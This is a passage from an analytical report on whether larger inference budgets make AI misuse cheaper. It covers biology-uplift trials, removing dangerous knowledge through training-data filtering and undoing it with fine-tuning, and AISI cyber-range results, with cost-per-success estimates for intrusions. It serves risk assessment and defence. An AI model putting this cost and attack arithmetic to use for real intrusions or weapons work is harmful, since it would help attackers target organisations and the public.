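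Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about inference scaling. Their test, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The agent has the tools for every kind of task at once and must choose among them, as a general assistant would. The team tested ten models and studied scaling on five: Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

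To lengthen a run, the software prompted the agent to continue whenever the agent tried to stop. Accuracy mostly fluctuated, and in coding it rose at first and then fell. On search tasks, two models stopped improving at roughly 96,000 and 112,000 tokens of history. Making four separate attempts instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by about half on average. But the agents often failed to pick the right one, so users would have received little of this gain. Having GPT-5 judge the attempts generally worked worse than letting each model judge its own. The gap between producing a right answer and recognising it was smallest in coding.

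The two studies differ in ways that could explain most of their disagreement. Li and colleagues kept the raw history, up to 196,000 tokens, and the tool descriptions alone could take up tens of thousands of those. AISI used mostly newer models, compacted the history and let runs continue to 5 million tokens or more. AISI also gave credit for any right answer, while General AgentBench made the agent commit to one. AISI's curves are therefore closer to what a user could get with a reliable way to check answers, and the results of Li and colleagues are closer to what a user would get without one, at least with the models of 2025. An intruder can usually check an answer reliably, for example by trying a stolen password on the account, but someone with ten conflicting answers about a pathogen usually can't check them outside a laboratory.

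### How tokens grow with human time

AISI has also compared the length of tasks directly with the tokens they need. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and for each one found the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve it. Against the time a skilled human needs, these minimums follow a power law,

tokens = a × (human time)^b

where a is a constant and the exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it takes about 1.6 times as many. The points scatter widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

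A footnote in AISI's summary also gives a rule of thumb: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. These figures imply a much higher exponent. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, so b = log 1,000 / log 60, or about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour working week, b is about 1.9.

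Loose rounding can explain only part of the difference. If a one-minute task takes 50,000 tokens and a one-hour task takes 3 million, the exponent b is exactly 1, but a task the length of a working week would take 120 million tokens, far short of billions. The rule of thumb may describe ordinary runs and the power law only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. The fit also omits tasks that no agent solved within its budget. If those tend to be long tasks that need very many tokens, leaving them out makes the exponent look lower than it is.

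Rereading the history each round could also raise the exponent, because total input grows with the square of the number of rounds until compaction begins. After that, each round uses about the same amount of input, and the exponent should approach 1. Rereading might explain steep growth between a minute and an hour, but the rule of thumb is just as steep between an hour and a week. AISI lists the paper that should contain the underlying data as forthcoming, so the exponent is uncertain for now.

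The uncertainty matters a lot for long tasks but little for short ones. The table below assumes that a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens at an average of 50 cents per million, a plausible price for Claude Opus 5.5 when most of the tokens are cached input.

| Human time | b = 0.7 | b = 1.0 | b = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 57,000 tokens, 3 cents | 17,000 tokens, 1 cent | 950 tokens, under 1 cent |
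| 1 hour | 1 million tokens, 50 cents | 1 million tokens, 50 cents | 1 million tokens, 50 cents |
| 40 hours | 13 million tokens, $7 | 40 million tokens, $20 | 530 million tokens, $265 |
| 2,000 hours | 205 million tokens, $100 | 2 billion tokens, $1,000 | 409 billion tokens, $205,000 |

A week of skilled work costs less than $300 in every column, which few people planning a serious crime would find prohibitive. A year of work costs between $100 and $205,000. The highest figure is comparable to a skilled professional's annual pay and would exclude most individuals but few organisations. These are prices for one attempt by a model that can do the task, so with a 10 per cent success rate, the average cost of a success would be ten times higher.

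Models also fail long tasks when testers set the token budget too low. AISI estimates that one of its cyber ranges takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At b = 1, that is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, close to the table's assumption. To judge misuse, McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the curve, because results at small budgets show what poorly funded people can do, and results at large budgets show what well-funded groups can do.

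### How far inference can replace training

A misuser with a weaker model could try to make up for it with more inference, as Ord suggested. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same performance. This agrees with Ord's rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.4. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on limits to training compute.

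His worked example gives a lower number. To reach 70 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude). The difference in compute is smaller, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. If the larger models had about three times as many weights, the smaller ones would have needed only about five times as much compute. A misuser may therefore need less extra inference compute to make up for less training compute than the headline figure suggests. However, the comparison averages over different models from different dates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

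The limits on this trade probably matter more than its exact rate. Ruiloba Portilla finds that using more tokens for inference brings diminishing returns in every period he studied, and that performance eventually plateaus, although newer models can generally use more tokens before it does. He thinks his results slightly weaken Ord's worry that long inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. But he says limits on training compute should still allow for some jump in ability.

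He also compares two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every budget. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a benchmark of tool use. He suggests that inference helps small models mainly on easier tasks. If so, someone trying to improve a small public model for misuse would benefit least on long and difficult projects, where the improvement would be most dangerous.

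### Predictions for different kinds of misuse

If a task's length determines its cost and feedback determines whether extra tokens help, larger budgets should help more with some kinds of assistance than others. The estimates in this table combine AISI's figures with rough guesses at how long each kind of work takes a person.

| Kind of help | Skilled human time | Tokens per attempt | Effect of a larger budget |
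|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Seconds or minutes | Hundreds to thousands | Small after the first few thousand |
| Writing a persuasive message | Minutes | Hundreds to thousands | Small |
| Intrusion in many steps | Hours to weeks | Millions to hundreds of millions | Large, until the model reaches its limit |
| Research project | Weeks to years | Tens of millions to many billions | Large where software can check results |

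Recall should level off early, as on HealthBench. *Think Fast* (2026) offers a way to measure how much a model can do with almost no inference, by estimating time horizons for models that answer without any written reasoning. Apart from a correction for guessing, it fits the success rate on a problem that takes a person time t as

success rate = f(β(log h − log t)), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

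Here h is the time horizon, the problem length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half, and β sets how sharply success falls as problems get longer. If most dangerous questions are shorter than h, limits on reasoning would offer little protection. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well beyond 64,000 tokens, which is a reason not to assume that all expert questions behave like recall. Part of that gain came from repeated guesses, which help only someone who can recognise the right one. The prediction would be wrong if models kept improving on weapons questions at millions of tokens per question while giving only one answer to each.

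A fraudulent email of 500 tokens costs about one cent at the Opus price. The model can't tell whether the email works until someone replies, so deliberating at length before sending it should add little. A fraud can last for weeks without being a long task for the model, because most of that time is spent waiting. If a model writes half of a 50-message conversation and each message has 100 tokens, it reads 62,500 tokens and writes 2,500, for about 30 cents without caching. The total cost should therefore depend on the number of targets. If an expensive reasoning model persuaded people much more often than a cheap one with the same information, task length would be a poor predictor of the cost of effective fraud.

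Of the kinds of misuse considered here, intrusion should gain the most from more inference, because it can take days of skilled work and a model can check many of its steps against the target's computers. Capable models should succeed more often as the inference budget grows, while weak models should stop improving early. If small budgets worked nearly as well as large ones, the important ability would be recall of known techniques, and monitoring for long runs would miss most of the danger.

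Research can take longer than any of these tasks, so uncertainty about the exponent affects it most. An agent that improves software can test each idea in minutes, while one that designs a new material may wait months for a result, and the experiments may then cost more than the tokens. A weapons project has the same difficulty. It may take a team years, but inference can replace only the desk work, so multiplying the whole project's length by a price per hour would give a poor estimate of its cost.

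## Biological and chemical weapons: stored knowledge, reasoning or laboratory skill

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon may lack published knowledge, the judgement to apply it, laboratory practice, or materials. A language model can provide knowledge it has learned and suggest what to do next, but it can't provide practice or materials. Extra inference mainly improves the suggestions, since longer reasoning doesn't add facts that the weights lack. Whether dangerous help requires long reasoning therefore depends on how often judgement is what the person lacks, and on how much reasoning good judgement takes. Nearly all the public evidence is about biology rather than chemistry.

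### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. About half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

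Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the much lower rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

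After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tripling is therefore unlikely, but the interval includes no effect and some harm. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, a larger share of people with models than without them had completed the step.

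A modest uplift on each task could compound over a long project. If a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The pooled estimate for the three central tasks is only 1.32-fold, so the gains did not multiply like this. The benefit varied between tasks, and participants who did well at one task were probably more likely to do well at the next.

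Hands-on skill was less of a barrier than the team expected. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, compared with 68.8 per cent of those with models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which is partly desk work because they had to decide which fragments and materials they needed. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the others.

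Mid-2025 models therefore failed partly at reasoning, and that part of the result could go out of date quickly. AISI saw a similar weakness in the models it tested up to October 2025. As agents, they could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design. For example, they put the pieces in the wrong order. Software can check some of this design work, so better models or larger token budgets would probably help here first.

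The AI help in the trial was very cheap. Each participant used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million over the eight weeks. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 1.4 million tokens would cost $28 even if all of them were output tokens. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link. However, AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. Both results are weak evidence about cause, because people may ask more questions when they are stuck or when they are working harder. Asking more questions is also different from having the model reason more about each one, which the trial did not vary.

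The trial is good evidence that cheap chat access to mid-2025 models, with four hours of training in how to use them, did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't cover the models of 2026, agents that do the design work themselves, or users who already have some training. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Someone attempting misuse would have to obtain both, so success rates outside the trial would presumably be lower with or without AI.

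### Novices at a screen

Models help novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use models had an accuracy of over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for people with only the internet, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high.

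| Test | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not reported |

Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, possibly less than the novices took. Experts still scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for novices using AI models.

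On that test, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices who could consult such models. Models working alone outscored these novices on several benchmarks, so the novices must often have asked poorly or rejected good answers. A larger token budget would help little when the user rejects a correct answer.

In Long-Form Virology, the exception in the table, participants with models did no better than those without. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on which the problem was based, which suggests that a model may add little when everyone has the right document. However, the result is less reliable because the organisers accidentally left a section out of the instructions for this benchmark and models sometimes refused to answer.

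Other evidence from the same study suggests that AI helped more through judgement than retrieval. Zhang and colleagues used a model to label what happened in each response, and found that access to AI raised the frequency of major error correction by 37 percentage points. Yet participants mostly rated explanations and information as the most useful help, and only 12 per cent chose error detection, so people may not notice which part of the help raises their score.

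On-screen tests thus show a much larger uplift than the laboratory trial, even though both used models from about the same time. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of manual skill. But it is a reason not to treat a high score on a virology test as an equally high chance of making a virus.

### Reasoning that costs a few cents

This help takes reasoning as well as recall, for example to work out why an experiment failed or which of two plans is sounder. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in experiments. Experts who could search the internet scored only 22.2 per cent on it, so the answers can't be easy to look up.

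Such help doesn't seem to require long or costly reasoning, since AISI saw models draft protocols in seconds. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a full minute of writing produces 6,000 tokens, which would cost 12 cents from Claude Opus 5.5. A misuser who needed 1,000 such answers during a project would pay $120, not counting the cost of supplying images or long documents. Most of the expense would come from testing the answers, as Hong's participants had to do with real cells.

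AISI's tests also show that models didn't need long chains of thought to outscore experts. Models first outscored biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting in the middle of that year, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Long chains of thought may account for some of the progress since then. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than experts on the biology questions and almost 90 per cent higher on troubleshooting, where experts scored 44 per cent. Performance in chemistry lagged behind but was catching up quickly.

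These comparisons combine the effects of better training and longer reasoning, so they don't show how much each contributed. Researchers can isolate the effect of stored knowledge more clearly by changing what a model learns during training.

### Taking the knowledge out

If two models differ only in whether certain texts were in their training data, any difference in what they can do must come from those texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, removing about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage.

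They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Someone who knew nothing and always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability each model gave to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the answers. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

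The team also wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use them, at least on questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract.

So a model that lacks the facts may still help a person who can supply them. O'Brien and colleagues note in a footnote that the person could also read what the search tool finds, in which case the model may add little. Similarly, in Long-Form Virology, people who had the main paper gained nothing measurable from AI. This pattern is less reassuring when the hard part is finding the right document among thousands or applying it to a failed experiment.

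Another defence, circuit breaking, is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It did stop models from using the abstract in the prompt. But no defence the team tested worked when an attacker both supplied the abstract and trained the model further on the missing subject.

Further training alone was much less effective. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Each attack took 17 hours on two advanced chips, or about $100 if a chip costs $3 an hour to rent. The team admits that an attacker who has the weights could easily pay for more computation, but it expects good training text to be harder to get, perhaps requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time.

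Later studies suggest that filtering can work even better, although they use medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, and the largest were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by inserting training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that was only filtered.

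Developers of models trained on biological sequences already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of one such model, Evo 2, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants.

These are small models by current standards, and none of the studies measured real weapons capability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a related method on models with at most 254 million weights. The method confines selected knowledge to a few of the weights and then deletes those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that the method will fail when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

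O'Brien's models answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment did not show whether a filtered model could work out the missing facts by reasoning for longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, making up for a 7,000-fold loss of training compute would take about 300,000 times as much inference. A 1,000-token answer would then need 300 million tokens, which would cost about $6,000 at the Opus price. The rule almost certainly doesn't hold at that scale, and Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning does little to improve answers to factual questions. Putting a few pages of the right text in the prompt would be far cheaper.

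This weakens Ord's example of a thief who spends heavily to get information about weapons from an inferior model. The thief could extract the information cheaply if it is in the weights, and would do better to look for a document if it isn't.

### Known weapons and novel ones

That reasoning depends on someone having already written the answer down. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk distinguish known weapons from novel ones. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

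Anthropic's choice of tests partly supports the view that CB-1 help is recall and CB-2 help is long reasoning. According to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company uses the Virology Capabilities Test for CB-1. Its automated tests for CB-2 are modelling and designing RNA sequences and predicting how well a viral shell will package its contents. A model can answer the virology questions in one go, while the RNA task involves hours of work with software.

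But as the virology scores show, CB-1 help already includes reasoning, such as troubleshooting and planning. This reasoning takes little computation because each piece is short. CB-2 help also takes more than long computation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, notes that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 rests on what human experts saw when they worked with it. The model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. A larger token budget may not fix those failings, since software can't check whether a strategy is wise. On medical conversations, which are similarly hard to check, scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

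The evidence for that verdict is thin. The reviewers agree with Anthropic's conclusion but estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, it had called its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

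A model can apparently give that much help and still fall short of CB-2, possibly because of how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, an earlier version referred to assistance for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing an expert is surely harder than assisting a team that has one. A model below CB-2 may therefore still be dangerous if a capable group uses it.

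Such a group is also the least likely to find inference too expensive. It would still have to test each design in a laboratory, which would probably cost much more than the tokens. The rarity of the expertise and the need for experiments give more protection here than the price of computation.

With known weapons, the price of inference gives almost no protection, because the necessary ability has spread to cheaper models. In June, Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, to be limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. It released the next version, Sonnet 5.5, with the same chemical and biological protections as the more expensive Claude Opus 5, and says it is treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This precaution doesn't prove that the model would enable a novice to succeed, but it means that someone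 seeking to misuse AI may need neither the most expensive model nor a long run of it.

### The missing curve

Running the same model on the same biology test at several token budgets would show directly how much its score depends on reasoning. AISI's large study of inference budgets did not test practical virology separately.

The CB-2 design task for Mythos 5.1 shows why a single budget isn't enough. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens, which the reviewers price at $50. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, and the reviewers put the pay of suitable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Their figures for pay and tokens alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, but the model also had access to a specialised chip. Ten million tokens would have cost $500, about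 the same as a participant's time.

A low score at $50 therefore doesn't show what the model could do for a group willing to spend $5,000. On a design task that software can score, results might keep improving with larger budgets, as they did on AISI's cyber tasks. The reviewers ask Anthropic to raise the budget, publish how the score changes with more inference, or justify the limit it chose.

A similar curve for the Virology Capabilities Test, with one answer per question, would show whether help with known weapons requires as little reasoning as it appears to. If scores kept rising into the millions of tokens, some of the dangerous judgement would require more reasoning than the trials so far suggest.

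## Cyberattack: what larger token budgets buy and what they cost

AISI has measured how a model's success on the same cyberattack tasks changes with its token budget, a measurement that is missing for biology. Many of the tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to obtain a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to recognise because the agent either has the text or doesn't.

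### Success rises with the logarithm of the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports joint tests with the security company Irregular on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. Many earlier models had stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

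On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they compared on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

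Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Some of these tasks may be solvable in shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues had five runs per task, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five about a third of the time.

These runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few came close to $100. AISI warns that the samples were too small for precise success rates and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the agent software.

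### Why the cost of a success falls and then rises

AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult challenges, the cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget grows. It is very high at very small budgets because almost no run succeeds. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it can't solve.

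In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens and a 50-million-token run costs $10, a 2-million-token run costs 40 cents. Each success then costs, on average, $8 at the small budget and $33 at the large one. The table covers other budgets by assuming that the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

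| Token budget | Chance of success | Cost of one run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7.40 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

Each 1 per cent increase in the token budget adds about 0.078 percentage points to the chance of success. At a success rate of 5 per cent, that is a relative gain of 1.6 per cent, so a larger budget lowers the average cost of a success. At 30 per cent, the relative gain is only 0.26 per cent, and a larger budget raises that cost. The average cost is lowest at a success rate of 7.8 per cent, where 1 per cent more spending brings a 1 per cent relative gain. Reaching that rate takes a budget of just under 3 million tokens.

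These figures include the cost of the full token budget for every run. If runs stop as soon as they succeed, the average run at the largest budget uses about 39 million tokens and a success costs about $26, still more than three times the minimum.

For $10, an attacker could make either one long run or 25 short runs of 2 million tokens each. The short runs' 5 per cent success rate is an average over many tasks, and all 25 would fail if this attack took 30 million tokens to carry out. If each short run instead had an independent 5 per cent chance against the same target, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the long run.

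An attacker who doesn't know which kind of target they face could start with short runs and pay for long ones only if those fail. Someone who can choose among thousands of poorly defended companies may never need long runs, because moving to the next target is cheaper, but a spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch targets.

### Two hours or fourteen

A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens it may use. AISI measures cyber horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, and estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

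Using twenty times as many tokens thus made the horizon six or seven times as long. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes about three times the tokens, whereas the power law for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens implies at most about twice. Reliable success may take more tokens because the budget has to cover slow runs as well as lucky ones.

A budget that is too small can also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they would double about every three months at the large one.

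The 14-hour figure is uncertain, however. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. It also says that without the small token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

The two-hour estimate, which apparently comes from a trend line through several models, poorly fits the results of two models on long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations, completed all six long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt within that limit, and always solved the last one when AISI removed it. For these two models, a well-defined job that takes an expert a working day may not require a large token budget.

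### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but an intruder has to move through a network in many steps, each depending on the last. To test this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company's internal network. According to The Decoder, it has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours. The table shows results from ten runs per model, each limited to 100 million tokens.

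| Model | Average steps completed | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not reported | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 3 |

The results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI added the other two in its later post, although The Decoder had earlier reported two completions for GPT-5.5. With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as reliable as the first. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten runs.

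A large token budget was necessary but not sufficient. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. Opus 4.6 had as many tokens as Mythos Preview but never finished.

McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they analysed on this range, including Opus 4.6, were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, though its average was high but below the full 32 steps. In its April post, AISI had written that the first version was still improving at the token limit and would probably continue beyond it. A much larger budget may therefore help weaker models more than the best one, at least on this range.

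An agent that doesn't finish an attack can still do harm. By the halfway point it may already have obtained valuable data, and a person could take over at the step where it stopped.

### Attempts that alert the defenders

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than well-defended networks. The agent starts every attempt with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and is not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

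Alerts would change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. On the range, a failure costs only tokens, and the next run starts afresh. On a real network, a failed attempt may warn the defenders, who then repair the weakness and shut the intruder out. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign in this way. The chance S that the attacker ever gets in satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, so

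S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p at 30 per cent and no defenders, S is 100 per cent, so an attacker who keeps paying for runs eventually gets in. If half of all failures end the campaign, S falls to 46 per cent however much money the attacker has. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would raise S to 75 per cent. When defenders notice failed attempts, additional runs become less valuable to the attacker and a better model becomes more valuable.

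It is unclear how much harder an operation becomes when an agent must also avoid notice. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale for the difficulty of a whole operation. Experts score each step separately for skills such as finding flaws and staying hidden, and the step's overall score is mostly that of the hardest skill. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for technical work and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2 overall. When Irregular applied the scale to a reconstruction of Russian espionage operations, staying hidden added almost nothing to the scores of the two hardest steps. But these scores measure difficulty for people, and an agent that tries many things quickly may be unusually easy to notice.

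RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In its own tests, one model built on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money. A network whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an intrusion may therefore be cheaper to attack than a test that starts from scratch would suggest.

### Large in tokens, small in dollars

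A run of 100 million tokens isn't necessarily expensive. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites AISI's technical paper for a cost of about $80 for the best run of Opus 4.6 at that length. At the model's prices of $5 per million fresh input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $500 as fresh input or $2,500 as output. The actual cost was much lower, presumably because most of the tokens were cached input.

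Some published estimates for Mythos Preview don't account for this. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, puts one run at $12,500 by pricing all 100 million tokens as output, at $125 per million. Bowley estimates $880. He starts from the $80 run, multiplies by five because Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and then more than doubles the result because the later steps are harder. But each run was limited to 100 million tokens, and the $80 run had apparently already reached that limit. The price difference alone gives $400, if both models used the same mix of tokens.

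| Estimate for one run of Mythos Preview | Cost per success at 3 in 10 | Cost per success at 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $12,500 (Breunig) | $41,700 | $20,800 |
| $880 (Bowley) | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| $400 (five times the Opus 4.6 run) | $1,300 | $670 |

Bowley compares his estimate with a human expert who charges $125 to $190 an hour, needs 14 hours and always succeeds, for a total of $1,750 to $2,625. He concludes that the expert is cheaper and at least as quick. But at $400 a run, the model is cheaper even at the lower success rate. AISI's own estimate of 20 hours would raise the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800, widening the gap.

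These wages are for legal work. A criminal has to find an expert who will break the law and keep quiet about it, and many would-be intruders presumably can't do that at any ordinary wage. The range also leaves out the work of getting into the network, which would take both a person and a model more time.

Suppose an extortion gang collects $100,000 from one in 20 successful intrusions and nothing from the rest. It averages $5,000 per successful intrusion, so it makes a good profit if each costs $1,300 in inference and a heavy loss if each costs $41,700. With these invented proceeds, whether the gang profits depends on whether the cost estimate treats tokens as cached.

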